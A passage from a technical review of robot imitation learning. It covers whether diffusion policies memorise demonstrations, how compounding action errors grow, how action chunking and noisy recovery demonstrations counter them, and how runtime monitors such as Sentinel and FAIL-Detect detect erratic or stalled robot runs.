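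These experiments rule out a crude lookup table, but a diffusion policy might still contain a better one. Both nearest-neighbour policies measured similarity directly from the recorded states, whereas ALT learned its measure. In the cup experiment, that difference alone raised success from 63 to 100 percent. Mishra and Manchester also say their policy is limited mainly by how it measures similarity between observations. A fairer test would try a lookup table with a learned similarity measure on Tool-Hang.

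### Staying close to demonstrated actions

Pan and colleagues offer a milder alternative, which they call manifold adherence. In their account, a generative policy's actions stay near the range of movements that experts would make, without necessarily copying any single one. To measure this, they add small errors to the expert's actions in simulation, so that the robot ends up slightly off course. They then take the *k* nearest training states, collect the actions recorded there as the columns of a matrix *A*, and compute

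$$\min_c \lVert a - Ac \rVert$$

for the action *a* that the policy predicts. This is the distance from *a* to the closest combination of the neighbouring recorded actions. Suppose every neighbouring action moves the gripper along the same straight line. A predicted action that deviates 3 millimetres sideways has an error of 3 millimetres, however far it travels along the line.

On Tool-Hang, regression and flow policies had similar errors on ordinary validation data, but the flow policies and the two-step policy designed by Pan and colleagues had lower off-manifold errors than the regression policies. In Push-T, using more integration steps made the sampled paths go round the block instead of colliding with it.

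However, the measure cannot distinguish replay from blending, because an exact copy of a neighbouring action and any weighted average of several neighbours both have zero error. Low off-manifold error is therefore compatible with He and colleagues' explanation. It also does not guarantee a correct action, since averaging neighbouring actions failed on Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues use these averages only to approximate sensible expert behaviour.

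### Longer training brings policies closer to their data

Memorisation can increase during training. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two policies on a simulated threading task, using separate sets of 200 demonstrations. They gave both policies the same unseen observations and starting noise. Early in training, the policies' actions became more alike, which suggests that they were learning something general about the task. Later, the actions became less alike, and each policy's actions moved closer to those in its own training set.

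The later policies had lower training loss at every noise level, but their loss on unseen demonstrations was higher near the end of denoising, when little noise remains. This increase was larger for observations with few training observations nearby. At low noise, only a few recorded actions are compatible with the noisy value, and the policy has even fewer examples to learn from where observations are sparse.

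These dynamics matter for complete task failures, because average success can rise while a policy gets worse in difficult starting positions. Sun and colleagues measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs from the same starting position succeeds:

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\big[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\big]$$

Here $q(c)$ is the success rate from starting position *c*. If a policy succeeds 50 percent of the time from one position and 10 percent from another, its average success rate is 30 percent, and with 32 attempts per position, $P_{32}$ is about 98 percent. If further training changes the two rates to 70 and 0 percent, the average rises to 35 percent, but $P_{32}$ falls to 50 percent because the policy can no longer do the task from the harder position.

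Sun and colleagues found this pattern in policies trained from scratch on 200 demonstrations per task, and in π0.5 trained on 65 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. For large *k*, pass@*k* peaked early and then declined while average success kept rising or levelled off. Using a second model to generate additional observations and actions helped prevent the decline.

He and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a diffusion policy has to overfit to work well. When they held back a third of a dataset for validation, the validation loss was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still could not accurately reproduce its training demonstrations. But this does not show that heavy memorisation is necessary. Sun and colleagues point out that the denoising loss is often a poor guide to how a robot will perform, so its lowest point may come too early to be a good place to stop training.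 The two results are compatible if a policy needs to train well past that point but loses rare successes when training continues too long.

### More demonstrations in more places

A policy that only replays demonstrations needs one close to every situation it will meet. Suppose 30 demonstrations cover cup positions 10 centimetres apart. Halving that spacing takes four times as many demonstrations, or about 120. If the cup's rotation also matters and its spacing must be halved too, it takes eight times as many. With two objects that can each move and rotate on the table, it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many, or 1,920. A policy that blends motions correctly could work with far fewer.

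*DROM* (2026) describes a language-guided diffusion system for several manipulation skills and gives evidence that such policies can go beyond their demonstrations. The system extended the demonstrated range of object positions by 11 to 38 percent horizontally and by an average of 6 percent vertically. For some objects, it also extended the range of rotations by 30 to 50 percent. *DROM* concludes that the model learned behaviours rather than memorising trajectories, but replay could also succeed outside the demonstrated range. A recorded grasp may tolerate a small change in position, and if the actions are defined relative to the object, a replayed motion moves with the object.

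New surroundings add far more variation than a cup's position on one table. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied this variation with tasks that included pouring water and arranging a computer mouse. To test the effect of surroundings, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with the same object in each of 32 environments, or 3,840 in total. Policies trained in more environments did better in unseen ones. The improvement roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of environments reduced the remaining shortfall by about the same proportion. When the training data covered only a few environments or objects, adding objects helped more than adding environments.

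The power law does not show whether the policies had stopped replaying demonstrations, because a lookup table could improve in a similar way as the dataset grows. If *N* demonstrations evenly cover a space with *d* kinds of variation, the distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, which is also a power law. To find out whether the policies were replaying, researchers would have to repeat He and colleagues' comparison of the robot's motions with the recorded ones at each dataset size.

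## Small action errors that grow until the task fails

A robot can also leave familiar situations through its own mistakes. Suppose a cup stands exactly where a demonstrator once put it, but every action the policy outputs is off by about a millimetre. Each error slightly changes where the arm is when the policy chooses its next action, so the errors can build on one another. Roboticists call this compounding error, and a simple recursion describes it:

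$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

The distance between the gripper and the demonstrator's path after *t* steps is $e_t$. Each step multiplies the existing distance by *L* and adds a new error ε. *L* is below 1 if the policy or the mechanics bring the gripper back towards the path, and above 1 if they carry it further away. If the gripper starts on the path, $e_t$ = ε(*L*ᵗ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

With ε = 1 millimetre and 20 steps, the gripper ends up about 9 millimetres off if *L* is 0.9, 20 millimetres off if *L* is 1, and 187 millimetres off if *L* is 1.2. If the open gripper has a centimetre of clearance on each side of the cup, the fingers still pass on either side of it at *L* = 0.9, however many steps the reach takes. At *L* = 1.2, the error exceeds a centimetre on the seventh step, and the robot misses the cup or knocks it over. This complete task failure doesn't show up in the training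 loss, which measures only ε, the error on the demonstrator's own path.

### The classical analysis

Ross and Bagnell analysed compounding error in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, restate the argument. Suppose that on the demonstrator's path the policy chooses a wrong action with probability δ at each step, and that after its first mistake every remaining step may go wrong. A task has *H* steps, so there are *H* chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil at most *H* steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

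$$\delta H^2$$

If δ is 0.001, this allows up to 10 bad steps in a 100-step task and up to 40 in a 200-step task. This limit grows faster than the task length, but not exponentially.

The argument works for choices such as chess moves, which are either right or wrong. But a robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, and a network that outputs 10.01 centimetres when the demonstrator moved 10 counts as wrong. By that standard δ is 1 at every step, so the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which *n* training examples reduce the average error to about 1/*n*, but the chance of matching the right value exactly stays at zero.

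### A stable system that imitation makes unstable

With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially even under favourable conditions. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and that both the actions and the robot's response vary smoothly. They also assume exponential stability, which means that the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. If $x$ and $x'$ are the states in two runs with commands $u$ and $u'$, then

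$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^t \lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert$$

with ρ below 1. This holds both when nobody reacts to the state and when the demonstrator is in control. The learner receives a set of demonstrations but doesn't know how the system responds to commands, and it can neither practise nor ask for more data.

The theorem concerns learned policies that are smooth and memoryless and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some systems that meet all the assumptions, a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's path to about $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. But its error when it runs by itself is at least proportional to

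$$\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; c\}$$

where *c* is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130.

The proof uses a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations and need opposite corrections. Each has two state variables, which can be pictured as a sideways deviation $x_1$ and a forward deviation $x_2$. With one choice of the paper's constants, the sideways deviation changes as follows:

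$$\text{System A: } x_1' = 1.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1 \qquad \text{System B: } x_1' = -0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1$$

Both systems settle when left alone. In system A, a sideways deviation makes $x_2$ negative, which pulls $x_1$ back. The demonstrator's command includes −0.6$x_2$, and an imitator that copies it cancels this pull, so the imitator has to correct sideways deviations itself. If it adds $u_1 = a x_1$ to the copied command, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + *a* in system A and by −0.9 + *a* in system B.

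The deviation shrinks only if *a* lies between −2.4 and −0.4 in system A, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system B. No value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, *a* = −0.25, still lets the deviation grow by 15 percent per step in either system, so 1 millimetre becomes 16 millimetres after 20 steps. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify which system the robot is in, because the demonstrator never lets a sideways deviation persist long enough to show how to correct it. But some runs start in a different region, where the right first action is hard to learn exactly, and a small mistake by the imitator there sends the system sideways.

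Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a simulated system built this way. As they trained an ordinary regression policy, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Sending random commands, or none, did worse at first but eventually beat all the learned policies, because the system settles when left alone. The experiment confirms that a policy's own reactions can cause small errors to grow. The system was designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary tasks such as picking up a cup.

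### Why diffusion policies may escape

The theorem doesn't directly apply to diffusion policies that execute action chunks. The spread of a diffusion policy's samples can depend on the observation, whereas the theorem requires the same randomness everywhere. Chunking also gives a policy a kind of memory, since later actions in a chunk depend on what the cameras recorded before the first action.

Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how randomness can help. Each step multiplies the deviation by either +1.1 or −1.1, and the policy has no information about which. If it picks a correction of +1.1 or −1.1 times the deviation at random, with equal odds, it cancels the deviation half the time and multiplies it by 2.2 in size the other half. After five steps, the deviation remains in only about one run in 32, but in that run it has grown about 50-fold. Randomness thus replaces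 steady growth in every run with a rare, large failure. They also prove that a broad class of policies with smooth average actions cannot avoid the problem entirely, although the damage may be much smaller.

They call their evidence for complex policies "very preliminary". Randomness is probably not why diffusion policies work on common benchmarks, since Pan and colleagues' two-step policy, which does not use it, did about as well as flow policies.

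If the system is unstable when left alone, a better policy design is not enough to stop errors from growing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which the error can double at every step, up to a cap, whatever algorithm learns from the demonstrations. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances.

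### How action chunks can stop the growth

If a policy's reactions make errors grow, reacting less often may help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does under certain conditions. While the robot executes a chunk of actions, the policy cannot respond wrongly to a deviation, so a stable system has time to reduce it.

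A simplified calculation shows how long a chunk has to be. Suppose each new prediction can make the existing deviation up to *G* times larger, and each step without a new prediction multiplies it by ρ. Over a chunk of ℓ steps the deviation changes by a factor of *G*ρ^ℓ, which is below 1 when

$$\ell > \frac{\log G}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

If *G* is 5, eight steps are enough when ρ is 0.8, but 32 are needed when the system settles more slowly, with ρ = 0.95. The theorem's minimum chunk length has the same form, with *G* replaced by an expression that depends on how strongly the policy reacts and how stable the system is. Once chunks are long enough, the error during a run is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

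The guarantee has three main conditions. The system must be stable without feedback from the policy. The learned policy must stabilise its own implicit model of the system, though that model can be wrong. The robot must execute the long chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first gives no protection.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the last condition on Tool-Hang, the simulated insertion task. They trained policies on 100 runs of an automated expert and gave them the exact state of the simulation instead of camera images. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised success sharply, while the number of actions predicted had much less effect. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

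Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm to them. But that controller stabilises only the arm. If the gripper nudges a cup 2 centimetres to the left, the controller does not correct the cup's position.

### Measuring whether errors shrink by themselves

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how often the stability condition holds in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as a trained policy's typical error, and replayed the following actions unchanged. He then fitted a growth rate to the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. If the rate was statistically clear, he classed the state as stable when the fitted rate meant the error at least halved over the measured period, and unstable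 when it meant the error at least doubled.

Over eight steps, 40 to 85 percent of the tested states were unstable, depending on the task. Over 24 steps, 3 to 31 percent were unstable, at most 5.5 percent were stable, and the rest were neither. The two runs typically separated quickly and then stayed about the same distance apart. In the recursion, *L* starts above 1 and falls to about 1, so a single constant describes a whole task poorly.

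This is evidence against the theorem's main assumption, but it doesn't show that chunking is harmful. The theorem allows a deviation to grow at first if it later decays, and a slow decay might not be visible within 24 steps. Goyal's preprint also reports only one disturbance per test and doesn't compare task success.

Having the policy make a new prediction after every action did not reliably solve the problem either. Goyal repeated the test this way, using the same random numbers in both runs. The frequent predictions often stopped errors from clearly growing, but errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task and did not in hundreds of others. The policies had learned what to do on the demonstrator's path but had few examples of returning to it.

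### Chunks also make up for missing memory

Reducing compounding error is only one explanation for why chunking works. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunks help mainly because human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most policies have no record of it. If an operator pauses for a second before inserting a part, a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no information about how long it has been waiting. Executing a chunk lets it get through the pause without that information.

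One study trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions the robot executed per prediction, from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as that number increased. With demonstrations from automated experts that didn't need to remember anything beyond what the policy could see, success was highest at or near one action per prediction. The study also added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert's behaviour in a task of attaching a table leg. Executing more actions per prediction then worked best again, which is good evidence that the demonstrator's memory affects how many actions the robot should execute at a time.

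Zeng and colleagues used the table-leg task to test compounding error as well. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, the policy still did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, it did best with close to one. They conclude that compounding error strongly affects the choice of chunk length only when data are scarce. This may explain why Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, who used 100 or fewer demonstrations, found that chunks helped a lot on Tool-Hang. Compounding error could therefore also matter for the cup, bag and fork policies, which learned from 100 demonstrations each, although the threshold of between 100 and 200 demonstrations comes from a single simulated task.

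A third explanation is that chunking helps because it bases actions on older observations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with delayed policies, which choose every action from an observation made several steps earlier and so can't respond immediately to their latest errors. On Libero, a simulated benchmark, delay alone produced the full benefit of chunking. On Robomimic, the collection that includes Tool-Hang, chunking did better than a constant delay, but a policy that varied its delay at random matched it. The researchers suggest that chunking works partly like averaging several predictors, because its actions come from observations of different ages.

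These explanations are compatible, and how much each one contributes probably depends on the task and the amount of data. But their remedies differ. More recovery data should reduce compounding error, while a policy that lacks memory needs more past observations as input.

### Late reactions

Chunking also slows a robot's reactions. The real Push-T robot executed 0.6-second chunks, so an event at a random moment could not affect its motion for 0.3 seconds on average, plus the time needed to compute a new chunk. If a robot using chunks of this length were tipping pills out of a bottle and a second pill started to roll just after a chunk began, the robot would keep tipping the bottle for almost the full 0.6 seconds.

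Zeng and colleagues tested a task much like this on real hardware. A two-armed robot had to tip exactly one pill onto a bottle cap and, in a second task, slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. They trained on 516 teleoperated demonstrations for the first task and 540 for the second. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials per setting, with the robot executing 2, 4 or 8 actions per prediction.

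| Camera frames the policy receives | One pill: 2 / 4 / 8 actions | Paper slip: 2 / 4 / 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 / 60 / 75 | 60 / 40 / 80 |
| 8 | 90 / 80 / 60 | 85 / 70 / 55 |
| 12 | 75 / 70 / 60 | 75 / 65 / 65 |

The robot did best with the longest chunks when its policy used two frames of history, and with the shortest when it used eight. Across both tasks, the eight-frame policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials when it executed two actions at a time and 23 of 40 when it executed eight, so reacting late caused more failures. The usual combination of two frames and long chunks succeeded in 31 of 40, and the four-trial difference from the best eight-frame result could be chance. Twelve frames did worse than eight at the shortest chunk length. Zeng and colleagues attribute such declines to the additional data a policy needs to learn from longer histories.

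The same trade-off appears in large pretrained policies. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that success on every tested task rose and then fell as the robot executed more actions per prediction. With a fixed chunk length, the robot also executes the same number of actions per prediction whether the gripper is crossing empty space or touching a cup. *Spatial Attention* (2026) gives this as a reason to vary the length during a run, since a fixed length cannot balance computing time against the need to respond to disturbances.

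Choosing the length well would require knowing when errors are likely to grow. Goyal trained a network to predict this from camera images and the arm's state. Its score for separating growing errors from shrinking ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on the demonstrations and policy runs that had enough examples of both. The network was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. Goyal did not use it to control a robot.

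### Jerks where chunks join

Each new chunk can also begin with a jolt. If the arm keeps moving at 20 centimetres per second while the policy takes 0.1 seconds to compute the next chunk, it will be 2 centimetres past its observed position when that chunk arrives. Unless the software allows for this, the first command may pull the arm backwards. The new chunk may also follow a different route from the old one, and some runtime monitors use this disagreement as a warning sign.

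Longer action chunks reduce the number of joins between chunks. The real Push-T robot made about 38 predictions per run, and would have made about 229 if it had executed only one action from each prediction. But Zeng and colleagues point out that delays cannot explain why chunks help in ordinary simulations, which pause while the policy computes.

Several methods smooth the transitions between action chunks by averaging overlapping chunks or by making each new chunk continue the old one. Averaging a plan that passes left of an obstacle with one that passes right can again produce a path into the obstacle. Zeng and colleagues also object that tying new actions to old ones makes the robot slower to change course. A robot that moves more smoothly may therefore be no better at stopping when a pill falls too soon.

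### Demonstrations that include recoveries

Researchers can teach the policy to get back on course after an error, instead of making it react less often. Skilled operators rarely wander off course, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return. Varying the starting positions, as the Push-T operator did, doesn't show the policy what to do after an error halfway through a run.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues deliberately add random noise to the demonstrator's actions before the robot executes them, but record the actions without the noise. Suppose the demonstrator commands 10 millimetres forward and the noise moves the gripper 3 millimetres to the left. The recording still stores 10 millimetres forward. At the next moment, it stores the demonstrator's correction to the right, together with the view from the displaced gripper. This gives the policy an example of how to shrink a deviation,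 and shrinking deviations brings *L* below 1.

Their second theorem applies even to systems that are unstable when left alone. It requires a demonstrator who corrects disturbances, smooth dynamics and policies, and noise below a certain size. If half the recordings contain noise and half do not, then

$$\text{error when running} \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the mixed demonstrations}$$

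where *T* is the number of steps, σ is the size of the noise, and both errors are squared distances. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. It also improves with larger noise, up to the permitted limit. The clean half is necessary because noise shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would learn the shifted path less accurately than the original.

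On HalfCheetah, this method of adding noise performed about as well as DAgger, an older procedure that runs the learned policy, has an expert label the states it reaches with the right actions, and trains again. Adding noise required only one round of data collection. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy's performance because it learned to imitate the noise.

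The demonstrators in these experiments were trained networks, which respond to a disturbance at once. A person operating the robot remotely reacts with a delay, so some recorded corrections would come late. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. Adding noise while the arm carries a full cup of water, for instance, would produce examples of recovery but would also spill the water.

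Corrections can instead target the policy's actual failures. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the table-leg task with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert takes over. They ran each policy, marked when a failed run went wrong, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded the expert finishing the task. Three rounds added 120 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations.

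The corrections mainly fixed basic manipulation errors, such as missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg. Policies trained on the expert that paused and repeated movements still aligned the leg over and over. The expert's corrections also contained pauses and repeated movements, so they may have reinforced this behaviour. Recovery demonstrations can therefore reduce complete task failures caused by drifting off course, but a policy that cannot track how long it has been aligning the leg may still never insert it.

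## Erratic and stalled runs, and whether monitors catch them

Agia and colleagues divide complete task failures into two kinds. In an erratic run, successive plans conflict, and the arm jitters or hits something, for example by slamming a table leg into the table. In a run without progress, successive plans agree but don't complete the task. The robot stalls, drifts away or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. It might, for example, keep aligning the table leg without ever inserting it.

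Agia and colleagues divided failures this way because they wanted to build a runtime monitor, a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when the policy appears to be failing. The alarm has to come quickly for an erratic robot, which can knock things over within a second, but a stalled robot usually leaves more time. Agia and colleagues count every failure that isn't erratic as a run without progress, though they concede that a finer division may be needed.

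### Four tasks with altered objects

The researchers trained a diffusion policy for each of four tasks, then changed the objects beyond anything in the demonstrations.

- In simulated Push-T, with 200 demonstrations, they stretched and rescaled the block. The policy tended to get stuck with the block over the target but facing the wrong way.
- In a simulated box-closing task, two mobile robots had 24 seconds to fold in three lids. The policy learned from 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 91 percent of runs. When the researchers changed the size of the box, success fell to 41 percent, often because the robots collided with the box or its lids.
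- In a simulated covering task, also with 50 demonstrations, the two robots had 13 seconds to pull a cloth over an object. Moving the object reduced success from 98 to 3 percent.
- A real one-armed mobile robot pushed a chair under a table, using a policy trained on 15 demonstrations. The researchers changed the chair's starting pose, and the chair tended to rotate away when pushed.

A script generated the box and cloth demonstrations, and the chair policy learned from hand movements in videos of people, so none of these three tasks used teleoperation. The monitors would work the same way on a policy trained on teleoperation demonstrations, but the mix of failures might differ.

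In the altered cloth scenes, the policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object. A policy that replays its demonstrations, as He and colleagues argue diffusion policies do, would fail this way, but the failure alone doesn't prove that this policy was replaying them.

### Comparing each plan with the previous one

The box-closing policy predicts 16 actions at a time, and the robots execute the first four before the next prediction. The last 12 actions of each prediction therefore cover the same time steps as the first 12 of the next. If the run is going well, the two predictions should agree where they overlap.

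Comparing one sampled plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy with two good routes might happen to sample left once and right the next time. The monitor therefore samples between 32 and 256 plans at each prediction and compares the two sets. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

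Here *a* and *a′* are overlapping actions from the old set of plans, and *b* and *b′* are from the new set. The similarity *k* is 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they become more different, and β sets how quickly.

Suppose plans that go left and plans that go right have a similarity of 0. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If half of each set goes left and half goes right, the distance is ½ + ½ − 2 × ½ = 0, so a policy that keeps planning both routes isn't counted as inconsistent. If the old plans are split evenly and the new ones all go left, the distance is ½ + 1 − 2 × ½ = ½. The distance therefore also rises when a policy harmlessly settles on one route.

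The monitor adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D_i$$

where *j* is the number of comparisons so far. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold that about 95 percent of successful runs stay below. Agia and colleagues set the threshold with 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the chair.

On box closing, the consistency score classified 96 percent of runs correctly. It caught 99 percent of failures and raised no alarm in 94 percent of successful runs. On Push-T, it was the only method tested with a balanced accuracy above 90 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 50 percent. Measuring how widely the sampled actions vary worked poorly on Push-T, because they can vary widely in successful runs too.

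A high score shows that plans conflict, but not that the policy was switching between two behaviour modes. Agia and colleagues suggest the broader explanation that a plan implicitly depends on how the scene will develop, so the next plan has to change if the block moves unexpectedly. This explanation fits better with Pan and colleagues' finding that flow policies on Push-T mostly produce a single cluster of actions from a given observation.

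The score also depends on how many actions the robot executes per prediction. On Push-T, the monitor caught 95 percent of failures when the robot executed eight actions, 78 percent with four and 61 percent with two. Agia and colleagues explain that the scene hardly changes within two actions, so successive plans are alike even in a failing run. Executing fewer actions per prediction helps a robot react sooner but can make this monitor less sensitive.

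### Late alarms and long runs

Because the total can only rise, a run can also cross the threshold simply by lasting longer. The box robots make a new prediction every 0.8 seconds, or about 30 in a full 24-second run. Suppose successful runs end after 20 predictions and every comparison adds exactly 1 to the total, whether the run is going well or badly. The total would then reach about 20 in successful runs and about 30 in failed ones. A threshold of 22 would separate them perfectly, but run time alone would separate them equally well.

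*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) concludes that summing scores over the whole run detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Agia and colleagues' results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. They report that the score grows faster in failing runs, and that it caught only 12 percent of failures in the cloth task, even though failed runs there also continue to the time limit.

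Either way, the alarms come late, after an average of 14.7 seconds in the altered box scenes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the same score on four other simulated tasks and found that in nearly all cases it raised the alarm only after an average successful run would have ended.

The usual accuracy figures don't show this problem because an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as a catch. An alarm raised after the cup has fallen counts the same as one raised before the gripper touches it. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral thesis that includes this monitor, Agia (2026) acknowledges that the monitor detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

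### Watching for progress

A robot that drops a cloth in the wrong place without moving erratically still produces consistent plans. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency score caught only 44 percent of the failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that analyzes the video. The full system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either monitor does.

The model receives the images so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Without the times, it could not easily tell a slow robot from a stalled one. It is instructed to write questions about the motion, answer them from the video and then decide whether the robot is failing. With the model added, Sentinel caught 93 percent of the failures in these tests, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

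For each monitor, the table gives the percentage of failures it caught, then the percentage of successful runs in which it raised no alarm.

| Test | Consistency score | Video model | Both (Sentinel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box closing, mostly erratic failures | 99 / 94 | 77 / 91 | 100 / 87 |
| Box closing, mostly no progress | 65 / 97 | 88 / 89 | 96 / 86 |
| Covering an object, mostly no progress | 12 / 93 | 85 / 93 | 88 / 89 |
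| Pushing a real chair | 80 / 90 | 90 / 100 | 100 / 90 |

Adding the video model did not help in every test. In the box test with mostly erratic failures, it raised the catch rate from 99 to 100 percent but also raised the false alarm rate from 6 to 13 percent, so overall accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent.

The chair test had 10 successful and 10 failed runs. Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of the successful runs. With so few runs, the true catch rate could be as low as about 69 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as about 45 percent.

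The results also depended heavily on which vision-language model was used as the monitor. GPT-4o was the best of three on box closing, but it flagged 95 percent of successful runs on the cloth task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on the cloth task but flagged 65 percent of successful runs on box closing. Agia and colleagues used the best model for each task, and for the cloth task they also took a majority vote over three prompts. Comparing models for a new task would require labelled runs of that task. All three models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be more reliable.

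GPT-4o needed video to detect failures reliably. When it received only the latest image, it flagged every successful box run as a failure, because a single image didn't show whether the lids had moved.

GPT-4o was also slow, taking 14 seconds on average to answer. In box closing, its alarms came 21 to 23 seconds into a 24-second run. The researchers applied the monitors to recorded runs, and these times seem to leave out the wait for an answer. In live use, many of the alarms would have come after the run ended.

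### Successful runs in unfamiliar scenes

A simpler kind of monitor checks only whether the scene is familiar, without using the policy's planned actions. Agia and colleagues tested three versions. Each uses an image or point-cloud network to convert the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measures how far this embedding is from those of successful runs.

In the altered box scenes, all three monitors flagged every run, including the 41 percent in which the policy still closed the box. A robot that stopped at the alarm would have abandoned all of these successful runs. The version based on the policy's own network raised its alarm after 1.6 seconds on average, when the robots had barely started. The consistency score flagged only 7 percent of the same successful runs. The unfamiliar box made failure more likely, but a monitor that uses only the scene has no information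 about whether the policy can cope with it.

Xu and colleagues looked for a better measure with FAIL-Detect, a framework that reduces each observation, planned action or both to a single score and compares it with a threshold that changes during the run. They compared nine such scores, including the consistency score, none of which used examples of failure. Failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, a single policy for putting a square nut on a peg dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted in several ways or never picked it up.

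The most reliable score came from a flow-matching model that Xu and colleagues trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into standard random noise. The score is the squared distance of the model's output from zero, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. For example, if the noise consists of 100 numbers, a familiar observation should score about 100, give or take 14, so a score of 200 would be a clear warning.

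They tested the scores on four simulated Robomimic tasks, including Tool-Hang, and raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through some runs. They also tested them on a real two-armed robot with two tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In the altered folding runs, a person pulled the towel during the run, or the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. For the spill, they used a green towel, although the demonstrations included only white and grey ones.

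The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. These averages are optimistic because someone deploying a monitor has to choose a score before seeing the results. The flow-based score was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot.

It was also faster, taking about 0.04 seconds per prediction, compared with 1.45 seconds for the consistency score on the same graphics card. Most of the difference arises because the consistency score samples 256 plans each time. Xu and colleagues found it too slow for their robot and left it out of those tests. Agia and colleagues describe the computation it needs as negligible, but they sampled only 32 plans at a time in two of their four tasks.

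Distinguishing unfamiliar scenes from failures remained difficult on the real robot. With thresholds based on runs in familiar scenes, most of the scores flagged too many successful runs in the altered scenes as failures, sometimes nearly all of them. Thresholds based on successful runs in the altered scenes worked better, but they require the robot to succeed several times in each new scene before the monitor is usable there.

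Some of these false alarms may have been correct. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs in altered scenes were often slow or jerky, and that perhaps they should count as failures. A jerky run next to a person could be a misaligned completion, which would justify an alarm.

### Requiring two warning signs

Römer and colleagues built a monitor, FIPER, that raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain at the same time. They argue that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and that its actions can be briefly uncertain in a successful run, but that the two together usually indicate failure.

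To measure unfamiliarity, they use two neural networks. One, *g*, has random weights that never change. The researchers train the other, $f_\theta$, to reproduce its outputs on observations *O* from successful runs. The score is the remaining disagreement:

$$s(O) = \lVert f_\theta(O) - g(O) \rVert_2$$

The networks agree on observations like those in training and usually disagree on others.

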